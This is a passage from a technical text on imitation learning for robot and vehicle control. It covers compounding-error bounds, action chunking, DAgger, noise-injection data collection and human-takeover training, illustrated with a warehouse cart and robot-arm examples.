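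The policy's extra cost grows more slowly when an expert could easily recover from a wrong action. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the policy's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can always bring the cart back to the centre line within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the aisle is. But in this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, which demonstrations do not measure. The next section describes DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method for collecting expert labels in those states.

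Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the square of $T$ is avoidable even with demonstrations alone. They study *behaviour cloning*, which means training a policy to predict the expert's actions from recordings, and they train it with the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the policy's expected payoff falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

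$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $R$ is the range of the total payoff from a run. The number of steps does not appear in the expression.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert in 1 percent of runs has a 99 percent chance of matching any single recording of the expert, but only about 1 chance in 100,000 of matching 1,150 of them. The probability that any of the 1,000 candidates departs from the expert at least this often and still matches every recording is therefore at most 1 percent. Each run counts as one test, so the result is the same whether runs last 50 steps or 5,000.

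The result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates, that the same rule apply at every step, and that the total payoff stay within a fixed range. If the engineers train a separate rule for each step, the bound grows by a factor of $T$. If every step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the run. With such payoffs and an expert who acts partly at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable unless wrong actions are easy to recover from. Because $n$ counts whole runs, a longer task still takes more time to record.

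Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with policies that copied an expert trained by reinforcement learning. After they adjusted the rewards for the length of the run, the gap between the walker's reward and the expert's did not depend on how long the walker had to walk. In the game, the gap decreased slightly as runs got longer.

### When actions are continuous

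Both bounds depend on how often the policy's action exactly matches the expert's. That standard suits the buttons of a game, but a policy almost never reproduces a steering angle to the last decimal. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that an algorithm can learn a function that changes at a limited rate to within about $1/n$ from $n$ exact samples, yet the expected share of outputs that differ from the correct one is still 100 percent. This means $\varepsilon = 1$, at which the quadratic bound exceeds the highest cost that a run can have and so guarantees nothing. Rounding steering angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible, but the rounding error could then compound.

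Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure how far the policy's action is from the expert's. They also assume that the machine is very forgiving. Take two runs of the same machine that start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$. The machine is *exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable* if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^t\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert.$$

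The effect of any disturbance thus fades exponentially. The recursion with $\lambda = 0.9$ meets this condition with $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Simchowitz and colleagues require the machine to be stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it.

Even so, they construct a family of problems in which execution error grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$. From $n$ demonstrations, an algorithm can bring the prediction error down to the order of $\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ describes how smooth the expert's policy is and $k$ how many inputs it has in the difficult part of the task. But for any algorithm that produces what they call a simple policy, at least one problem in the family leads to an execution error of at least

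$$C_2\min\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

A simple policy uses only the current state and changes smoothly with it. Any random noise it adds is of the same kind in every state. $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's response can change. They also set the level at which the bound stops growing, because the bound may not hold for a policy with more abrupt responses.

Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 132. If prediction error falls as the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations, offsetting that factor takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. The theorem applies to any training method that cannot try actions on the machine, including behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even if the algorithm knows the cost of every state and action.

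If the machine may be unstable when left alone, the factor worsens to $2^H$, which exceeds a thousand after ten steps. This applies to every policy, including those with memory and abrupt responses. The proof requires enough state variables, at least 37 for a 50-step run. No method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth on every machine of this kind.

### Two machines with the same recordings

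The proof for stable machines uses two machines whose demonstrations look identical. Each has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the relevant part of the demonstrations, $x_1$ is always zero, so the recordings show how the expert reacts to $x_2$ but not to $x_1$.

Suppose the policy copies the expert's reaction to $x_2$ and responds to $x_1$ with strength $a$. With one choice of numbers from the paper's construction, each step multiplies $x_1$ by $1.5 + a$ on machine A and by $-0.875 + a$ on machine B. The expert for machine A uses $a = -1.5$ and the expert for machine B uses $a = 0.875$, so each removes a deviation in one step. Either response would more than double the deviation at every step if used on the other machine. The best compromise is $a = -0.3125$, which gives factors of 1.1875 and −1.1875. Even then, a deviation of 1 mm grows to more than 5 m in 50 steps.

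Both machines are stable if the policy does nothing. On machine A, a deviation in $x_1$ changes $x_2$, which then pushes $x_1$ back. The expert's reaction to $x_2$ cancels that push, and the expert makes up for it by correcting $x_1$ directly. The recordings don't show this correction, so a policy trained on them copies only the cancellation. The danger here therefore comes from combining a stable machine with an imperfect copy of a stable expert.

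The full construction also contains a region where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. The expert goes from there to exactly $x_1 = 0$, but the learned policy misses by a small amount, and this first error then grows.

A cart whose steering might be reversed poses a similar problem, because recordings of straight driving do not show which way to turn the wheel. In practice, engineers would find out by turning the wheel once. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the dynamics removes the difficulty, since an algorithm could then consider only policies that keep the machine stable. For such a policy, they prove that execution error is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the total prediction error, however long the run. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, that factor is $10(2+L)$.

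The exponential and horizon-free results are compatible because they measure prediction error differently. For a robot's joint movements, measuring error by distance is more realistic. But the exponential theorem concerns the worst problem in a family, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, showed no growth. Experiments are needed to determine how common the bad cases are among real robots.

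### More complex policies and more varied recordings

Policies that are not simple can avoid the exponential growth on these machines. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one state variable that is multiplied at each step by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$, where $\rho$ is now a known number greater than 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy with memory can work out the sign from how the state changes after one action, and cancel the deviation from then on. A policy without memory can alternate between the two possible corrections. One of them is right, so the deviation disappears within two steps, growing by at most a factor of $2\rho$ before then.

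Choosing between the corrections at random also usually works. After $t$ steps, the deviation remains with probability $2^{-t}$, but in those rare runs it has grown by a factor of $(2\rho)^t$. A further theorem shows that, for a broad class of smooth policies with random actions, the policy's error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly than the prediction error as data accumulate.

In simulations of the difficult system, an ordinary neural network trained by behaviour cloning strayed further and further. During training, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its execution error rose. A Diffusion Policy did better, and better still when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Random actions caused larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than any learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. These results confirm that the construction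 works as intended, but they give little idea of how large the problem is on an ordinary robot, because the system was built to make imitation fail.

The other remedy is to record more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues call the expert's data *well-spread* if, at every step after the first, the states have a probability density that changes only gradually over a region and puts little probability near the region's edge. In the two-machine example, the recordings would then include states where $x_1$ is not zero and show the right correction. If the expert keeps the machine stable and the prediction error is already small, execution error is at most a multiple of the prediction error, plus a term that accounts for the region's edge. The multiple grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This bound holds even if the machine is unstable when left alone. Skilled operators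 keep to a narrow path, so engineers have to add variety, for example by adding noise to the operator's commands.

### Action chunking

*Action chunking* changes the policy but not the training data. The robot carries out several predicted actions before the policy uses a new observation. In some systems, this interval is as long as half a second to a second.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* why a robot can do better by looking less often. Each time the policy looks, it can react wrongly to a deviation. Between looks, a machine that is stable when left alone reduces the deviation by itself. They prove that, on such machines, carrying out sufficiently long chunks of actions between looks prevents errors from growing exponentially, without any change to the demonstrations.

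Suppose a robot arm has a built-in position controller that removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, while the policy overreacts and adds two tenths of the deviation it last observed. If the policy receives a new observation at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, or 114 percent over eight steps. Now suppose the policy receives a new observation only every eight steps and outputs a chunk of eight actions. If only the first action contains the overreaction, the deviation falls to 53 percent of its original size over the eight steps. If all eight actions contain it, the deviation still grows, but only by 57 percent.

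Chunking suits many robot arms because the policy only outputs target positions, which a fast low-level controller then tracks. It does not suit the cart, which drifts 4 cm sideways in 0.8 seconds at 1.5 m/s when its steering is fixed and its heading is wrong by 2 degrees. Chunking alone cannot guarantee success on unstable machines, since the $2^H$ theorem rules out every remedy that leaves the recordings unchanged.

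### A test of why chunking works

Chunking might also help for a reason unrelated to compounding error. Human operators act partly from memory, while most policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. If an operator pauses for ten steps before grasping an object, every frame of the pause looks the same. The policy has no record of how long it has been waiting and may wait indefinitely, but a chunk of actions can continue past the end of the pause. This is consistent with the behavior of Cowling's arm, which often stayed in its rest position until Cowling cut the idle moments from the recordings.

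In August 2026, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They trained Diffusion Policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of these actions (the chunk length) the robot executed before it took a new observation. In a simulated task where the robot picked up a table leg and screwed it into a table top, policies trained on 200 human demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length. When the demonstrations came from a memoryless expert, a script that used only the current and previous state, policies did best with a new observation after every action. Switching from human to memoryless experts had the same effect in three other simulated tasks. In the table-leg task, adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made longer chunks useful again.

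Zeng and colleagues first varied the amount of data to test the role of compounding error. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, policies did best when they executed four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the results only slightly in favour of executing fewer actions at a time.

If chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding error, corrections should help most when chunks are short and the policy takes new observations often. Zeng and colleagues then added corrections for each of five chunk lengths. A person watched failed runs and marked when each began to go wrong, and the scripted expert took over from that point. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data in each of three rounds. The best chunk length did not noticeably change for policies trained on the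 expert with hidden pauses, and the advantage of short chunks grew slightly for those trained on the memoryless expert.

The corrections reduced basic failures such as missed insertions, but policies trained on the expert with pauses still got stuck waiting or realigning the leg. Zeng and colleagues conclude that, once there is a moderate amount of data, compounding error matters less than the expert's use of memory. The test with corrections supports this conclusion less strongly than the comparison of experts does. Corrections from the expert with pauses contained the same pauses, so they may have reinforced the problem. Policies trained on the memoryless expert already did best with the shortest chunks, so corrections could hardly have shifted the best chunk length lower. Both tests of compounding error used a single simulated task.

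Zeng and colleagues' conclusion conflicts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which longer chunks helped on another task even though the expert used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang's training set was too small, or that the expert's success rate of about 70 percent distorted the data. Keeping only successful runs can make an expert appear to act on hidden information. Zeng and colleagues' result with 100 demonstrations supports the first explanation.

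If missing memory is the main problem, giving the policy more frames should reduce the need for chunking. Zeng and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two frames, the policy did best when it executed eight actions at a time, succeeding in 15 of 20 trials. With eight frames, it did best with two actions at a time, succeeding in 18 of 20. The difference between 15 and 18 successes could easily be due to chance, but a second task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag, showed the same shift towards shorter chunks. On both tasks, policies with 12 frames had lower peak success rates than those with eight, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to longer histories requiring more demonstrations.

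## Collecting examples in the states the controller will reach

Compounding error begins when the policy takes the machine into states that are missing from the demonstrations. Engineers can respond by collecting examples in those states. In ordinary runs, a careful driver keeps the cart within a centimetre or two of the centre line. If the engineers jolt the steering while the driver is in control, they can also record how the driver corrects offsets of 5 or 10 cm. Or they can let an early version of the policy drive, perhaps until the cart is wedged against a rack, and ask the driver what to do at each point along the way.

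### DAgger

Ross and colleagues published the standard method for collecting wherever the policy goes. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty data set and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, run the machine with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert $\pi^*$ chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the current policy does.
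3. Have the expert label every visited state with the action they would have taken there, whichever of the two was in control.
4. Add these examples to those from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

Engineers usually set $\beta_1 = 1$, so that the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. In the simplest version, the policy controls the machine alone in every later round. Alternatively, $\beta_i$ can shrink by, for instance, half each round, which keeps poor early policies from filling the data set with useless states. Even a small $\beta_i$ changes which states the machine visits. When $\beta_i$ is 1 percent, the expert acts at least once in 39 percent of 50-step runs.

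Suppose the cart's first policy drifts to the left. The second round then adds pictures taken 10, 20 and 30 cm left of the centre line, each with the driver's label "steer right". The next policy corrects the drift but may swing too far to the right, and the third round adds pictures from that side. Because the old examples stay in the data set, the policy doesn't unlearn one correction while it learns the next.

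### The no-regret argument

The proof treats the rounds as a problem in *online learning*, where an algorithm commits to a policy in each round, then learns how large its loss was, and may change the policy for the next round. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ in round $i$. The algorithm is *no-regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi) \le \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

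Ross and colleagues define $\ell_i(\pi)$ as the prediction error of $\pi$ in the states visited in round $i$, so when the policy $\hat\pi_i$ drives alone, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its prediction error in its own states. If $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the rounds together, the $N$ policies have an average error of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ in their own states, and at least one of them must meet this bound.

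Retraining on all earlier data is a known no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, as it is for a linear rule with squared error and a penalty on large weights. In that case $\gamma_N$ falls roughly as $1/N$. The linear bound from the previous section then gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, if each round contains unlimited data. With only a few runs per round, the proven number of rounds grows with $u^2T^2$. For 500 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and $u = 5$, the middle term is 2.5, whereas the quadratic bound for demonstrations allows 250. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

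The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon_N$ and $u$ are both small. The error $\varepsilon_N$ is measured over the whole data set, including the states near the rack, so it stays large if no candidate policy can both drive straight and recover. The term $u$ is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert then takes over. It is small only if mistakes are easy to repair, a condition that Foster and colleagues call *recoverability*. At the edge of a loading dock, one wrong turn can ruin all the remaining steps, so $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

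DAgger can learn to drive off a cliff because it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert would simply hold the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate, so a policy that goes over early may have a low error rate. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the current policy drive until a random moment, when the car tries one action. The expert then finishes the run, and the training example records the total cost of the rest of it. The policy learns to choose actions with low costs rather than just match the expert, but each run supplies only one example. AggreVaTe can also fail if the expert is better than any policy it could learn. If only the expert can safely take a short road between two cliffs,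 the recorded costs still favour that road because the expert finished the runs.

### Results in two games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in 2011 on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each game image, and a linear rule learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. With an earlier method, which randomly mixed the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Policies trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes.

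In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so policies that copied its demonstrations often got stuck directly in front of one. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and its policies learned to get out of them. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, they covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long, or 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round.

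A planning program can label any number of states consistently, but people find it harder to say how they would steer a vehicle that isn't responding to them. Tests with a high-speed self-driving car in *Deep AutoRally* are consistent with this. DAgger improved performance on tasks with clear objectives when the expert was an algorithm. For complex tasks with a human expert, such as using raw images to avoid obstacles, the researchers preferred training on a fixed set of recordings. Takeovers, covered in the next section, avoid the problem of an unresponsive vehicle by giving the person control.

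### Shifted cameras and noisy commands

Engineers can sometimes collect off-path examples while the machine stays on the path. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a car with three cameras behind the windshield. The left camera records roughly what the centre camera would record if the car were further left. The engineers simulated other shifts and rotations by distorting the image from the nearest camera as if the ground were flat. This warped trees and other cars but did little harm to training. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that they paired the shifted images with steering commands that would bring the car back to the middle of its lane. In operation, the network needed only the centre camera.

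This method costs little and endangers nobody, but it works only where engineers can calculate the right response. They can use geometry to find the steering angle for a car half a metre off centre, but they have no comparable formula for a cup slipping out of a gripper.

*DART* (2017) instead disturbs the expert. While a person or program demonstrates the task, random noise alters the commands, so the recordings include the expert's corrections. The noise should push the machine about as far off course as the learned policy would. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), DART adds normally distributed noise to the expert's actions, trains a policy on the recordings, and chooses the next noise level to make the policy's actions as likely as possible under it. If the policy's steering typically differs from the driver's by 1 degree, the next noise has a standard deviation of 1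 degree. All the recordings come from the disturbed expert, so the policy never has to control the machine during collection.

Good performance while collecting examples matters most for machines that can fall over. During training on a simulated humanoid, DART reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5 percent, while DAgger ran policies whose reward was 80 percent lower than the supervisor's.

### One round of noise

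DART still alternates between recording and training. Zhang and colleagues argue that, in theory, one round with a fixed noise level is enough. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record a share of the runs, for example half, without any disturbance.
2. In the other runs, add noise to every command before the machine carries it out. The next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi^*(x_t) + \sigma_u z_t)$, where $f$ is the dynamics, $\sigma_u$ sets the noise level and $z_t$ is a random vector of length at most 1.
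3. Store the command that the expert gave, $\pi^*(x_t)$, not the disturbed one.
4. Train a policy on all the runs by ordinary behaviour cloning.

Training the policy on the disturbed commands would teach it to reproduce the noise. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this ruined the policy at high noise levels, while training on the clean commands improved it.

The undisturbed runs are necessary because noisy runs alone can miss the states near the target. In a simple example, a machine moves by exactly the commanded amount and an expert always returns it to its target in one step. Under noise, each later state differs from the target by one random disturbance. If the commands have many components, nearly all disturbances are about equally long, so the recorded states form a shell around the target with almost nothing in the middle. A policy could match the expert everywhere on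 the shell and still err at the target. A single undisturbed run would expose this mistake because undisturbed runs spend their time at the target.

The guarantee assumes that the machine is stable under the expert's control. Unlike action chunking, it does not require the machine to be stable when left alone. The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics and policies are smooth, meaning their slopes change only gradually. A gripper that makes sudden contact with an object violates this condition.

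The cart shows why examples slightly off the path are enough. At each step, the driver's steering reduces any offset to nine tenths of its size. Suppose the policy's error is below 1 mm everywhere within 1 cm of the driver's path. If the cart is 1 cm away, it can be at most 9 + 1 = 10 mm away after the next step, so a cart that starts within 1 cm of the path stays within 1 cm. Recordings from the centre line alone cannot show whether the policy meets this condition, but runs with added disturbances can. If a random offset with a standard deviation of 5 mm is added at each step while the driver keeps correcting, the cart's positions have a spread of about 11 mm around the path.

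Even with many state variables, the examples don't have to fill the whole neighbourhood of the path. Policy errors and the noise both act on the machine through the commands, so they push it in the same directions, and directions that the noise hardly reaches are also hard for policy errors to reach. The noise pushes the machine furthest in the directions in which deviations grow most. To a first approximation, the covariance of the deviations is $\sigma_u^2 W_t$, where the controllability Gramian $W_t$ describes how strongly earlier disturbances affect the state at time $t$.

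Leaving out constants that depend on stability and smoothness, the theorem states, for half disturbed and half undisturbed runs,

$$J_{\text{traj}} \lesssim \frac{T}{\sigma_u^2}\,J_{\text{demo}}.$$

$J_{\text{demo}}$ is the policy's squared prediction error on the mixed recordings, summed over a run. $J_{\text{traj}}$ is the squared distance between the policy's run and the expert's, in both states and actions, with each step's contribution capped at 1. The multiplier grows with the number of steps $T$, but not exponentially as it can with undisturbed demonstrations. Weaker noise gives a weaker guarantee because mistakes in how the policy reacts to offsets then add less to the squared prediction error. Halving the noise cuts their contribution to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend noise as strong as the smoothness conditions allow, whereas DART reduces its noise as the policy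 improves.

The comparison used HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, with runs of 300 steps and experts trained by reinforcement learning. DAgger and DART received the same total number of runs, divided into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, injecting sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as either method, with all the data collected in one round. On the humanoid, noise injection reliably improved the policy, while poor runs by early policies hurt DAgger's results and overly aggressive shaping of the noise hurt DART's. DAgger was tested with only one mixing level, and other settings might change the results.

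Adding noise can reduce the amount of data collected. At the strongest level Zhang and colleagues chose for the humanoid, falls cut the number of recorded steps to 80 percent of the maximum. A simulated humanoid can fall hundreds of times without damage. The researchers acknowledge that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, and they leave open how much repeated interaction would add in practice.

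### The case for asking the expert

Whether interaction saves effort depends on how engineers measure effort. Foster and colleagues prove that, if they count whole labelled runs, no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning for every set of candidate policies, though interaction can help in particular cases. In one of their constructions, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second move repairs any mistake. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the repair. In another, a state that the expert never visits would reveal which of two candidate policies is the expert's. Interaction helps there only if the method deliberately visits that state, which DAgger does not do.

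Engineers don't have to label whole runs, however. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their method, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one random state from the run, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy before the next run. With $N$ labels and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, the expected payoff falls short of the expert's by at most

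$$\frac{uT\,(\ln|\Pi| + 2\ln(1/\delta))}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose a run of the cart has 500 steps worth one point each, a wrong action loses at most 5 points, and there are 1,000 candidate policies. About 1,600 labels then guarantee, with 99 percent probability, a shortfall of at most roughly 25 points. Just over three recorded runs contain 1,600 states, but those states are nearly alike.

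An interactive label usually takes the expert more effort than a recorded step, say $C$ times as much. Li and Zhang's guarantee for Stagger is better than the one for behaviour cloning if $C$ is well below $R/u$, where $R$ is the range of the total payoff. For the cart, $R/u$ is about 100. But this comparison leaves out machine time. Since each label requires a separate run, the cart would have to drive for about 11 hours to collect 1,600 labels, even if every run stopped at the chosen state.

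Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated walking and running tasks. On several, it matched or beat behaviour cloning while using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The theory assumes a limited choice of actions that the policy can match exactly, so it does not cover these tests, which used continuous actions.

Li and Zhang also studied a hybrid that starts from demonstrations and then queries the expert for labels. In their example, the expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a policy that hasn't been taught how to leave gets stuck. Behaviour cloning gets no examples from the rest area, because the expert never goes there, and Stagger's early policies keep falling off the cliff. The hybrid learns the edge from demonstrations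 and then needs only a few labels to learn how to leave the rest area. Adding random noise to the expert's actions would eventually take it to the rest area too, but in Li and Zhang's simulation the expert spends more than 90 percent of its time on the edge, where a wrong action is fatal.

### When to use noise and when to ask

These results are compatible. Li and Zhang compare interactive labels with undisturbed demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues do not compare methods by label cost. Neither paper shows whether engineers would gain more for the same money by adding noise to demonstrations or by asking the expert for labels. The answer probably depends on the machine and the expert.

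Noise injection needs an expert who recovers reliably. If the driver overreacts to each jolt and the cart swings wider, the policy learns to do the same from the recordings. DAgger does not require the expert to drive after the first round, but its bound still assumes that an expert could recover from a mistake with little additional loss. Zhang and colleagues describe stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability, so irreversible mistakes undermine both methods.

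The disturbances must also be safe. Engineers can limit the size of a jolt and switch it off near people, but they cannot predict what an early policy will do. DAgger is therefore riskier on a real machine unless someone can stop the machine in time. It is more attractive in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a program can often provide the labels. With a human expert, labeling takes less work with added noise than with DAgger, because the operator produces the labels by driving.

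Some failures lead to states that no reasonable disturbance would produce. For example, the cart's policy might mistake an open doorway for the next aisle and turn into it. Jolting the steering by a few degrees will never take a competent driver through that doorway, so the recordings won't show the way back. One run under the policy's own control would take the cart through the doorway, where examples of the way back could be collected. The stability theorem doesn't rule out such mistakes, because it guarantees a good result only if the prediction error on the recordings is small, and a policy that confuses doorways with aisles may not meet that condition.

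### The same loop for dynamics models

A dynamics model also needs data from the states its planner will reach. Because the planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose the cart's planner compares 100 routes that all take equally long, and the predicted times have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 second. The chosen route will look about 2.5 seconds faster than it is. With 10,000 routes, the gap grows to about 3.9 seconds, although the model is no less accurate on average.

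Engineers can correct a learned model with a procedure that resembles DAgger but needs no expert to label the data. They fit a model to some initial data, let the planner control the machine, add the recorded states and actions to the data set, refit the model and repeat. If the model wrongly predicts that a cart can take a corner at full speed, the planner will try it, the cart will slide, and the next model will predict the slide. DAgger's no-regret argument also applies if the loss in each round is the model's prediction error when its own planner chooses the actions.

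Accurate predictions for the chosen plan do not make it a good plan, however. Let $J(p)$ be the true cost of plan $p$, $\hat J(p)$ its predicted cost and $e(p)$ the size of the difference. If $\hat p$ has the lowest predicted cost and $p^*$ is the best plan, then

$$J(\hat p) \le \hat J(\hat p) + e(\hat p) \le \hat J(p^*) + e(\hat p) \le J(p^*) + e(\hat p) + e(p^*).$$

Running the routes the planner chooses reduces $e(\hat p)$ but not necessarily $e(p^*)$. If the model wrongly predicts that the best route is slow, the planner never chooses it. The data set should therefore combine the planner's runs with demonstrations or deliberate experiments.

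When a planner is free to choose its path, its first plans may be dangerous because they rely on the model's errors. This problem does not arise in Lederer and colleagues' repeated runs along an intended path, because the path is fixed in advance. Koller and colleagues limit the danger by requiring every plan to end in a safe set, but this slows exploration.

In *Deep AutoRally*'s experiments, imitation generally needed less data than learning a new dynamics model. But where DAgger helped, the expert was a model predictive controller, so the reduction in data depended on already having a usable model.

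## Human takeovers as training examples

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action at every step while the policy controls the machine. People find this hard, so when the expert is human, engineers often let them take over the controls instead and train the policy on their corrections.

### Why people label badly without control

A driver steering a cart sees how it responds and adjusts. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that DAgger takes this feedback away. In DAgger's simplest version, the policy drives alone and the driver's steering has no effect. Suppose the cart drifts left and the driver turns the wheel 2 degrees to the right. The cart doesn't respond, so they turn the wheel to 5 degrees and then to 10. The data set now holds three different labels for nearly the same situation, and steering at 10 degrees could send the cart into the opposite rack.

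Letting the expert act with probability $\beta$ at each step restores some feedback, but only intermittently. With $\beta = 0.5$ and ten steps a second, control switches between the expert and the policy about five times a second, and the steering seems to respond late. Kelly and colleagues cite research on pilots, who tend to overcorrect when they know an automatic system limits their authority. Switching can also destabilise a machine that the expert and the policy could each keep stable alone. A larger $\beta$ gives the expert more control but makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations, and it isn't clear how engineers could choose a good value in advance.

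With a robot arm, even labeling the recordings is difficult. A person can label a recording of a car by turning a steering wheel, but Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, see no obvious way to do the same for recordings of a robot handling objects, partly because each command has so many components. Their two-armed mobile robot has 20 degrees of freedom.

### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues' answer is human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger:

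1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive while the expert watches.
3. When the machine enters a state that the expert considers unsafe, the expert takes over and keeps sole control until it is safe again.
4. Store only the steps in which the expert was in control.
5. After each round, add these steps to the data set, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

The data from round $i$ are

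$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t) = 1\},$$

where $g(x_t)$ is 1 while the human is in control. The human action $\pi_H$ depends on the full state $x_t$, whereas the policy receives only the observation $o_t$, so the person may react to something that the policy cannot detect. DAgger's bound does not carry over, because it requires labels in every state that the policy visits.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger against DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 labelled steps and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies improved faster and more steadily than DAgger's, which became erratic in the later rounds. By the fifth round, DAgger's $\beta$ had fallen from 0.85 to 0.44, so the policy was in control more than half the time. Kelly and colleagues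 suspect that the apparent lag made the driver's labels less accurate.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, for about a kilometre each. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They acknowledge that this is too little driving for firm conclusions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because HG-DAgger collects all its new labels in dangerous situations, while DAgger collects them throughout the drive.

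### What a takeover log contains

Suppose the cart's policy mistakes a shadow for a rack and starts to steer away from it. The driver takes over two seconds later, steers the cart back to the centre line for three seconds and lets go. The log then has four parts:

| Part of the log | Time | In control | Value for training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | before 0 s | policy | probably acceptable actions, since nobody objected |
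| Error and reaction delay | 0 to 2 s | policy | wrong actions, with the right ones unknown |
| Recovery | 2 to 5 s | driver | labels for a situation that the policy could not handle |
| Return of control | after 5 s | policy | actions in a situation that the driver judged manageable |

All four parts are equally good examples for training a dynamics model, but the second part harms a policy if training treats the recorded actions as correct. The log records when the human took over but not when the error started, which is where this part begins.

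HG-DAgger avoids the problem by keeping only the recovery, but this discards most of the log, including long stretches in which the policy did well.

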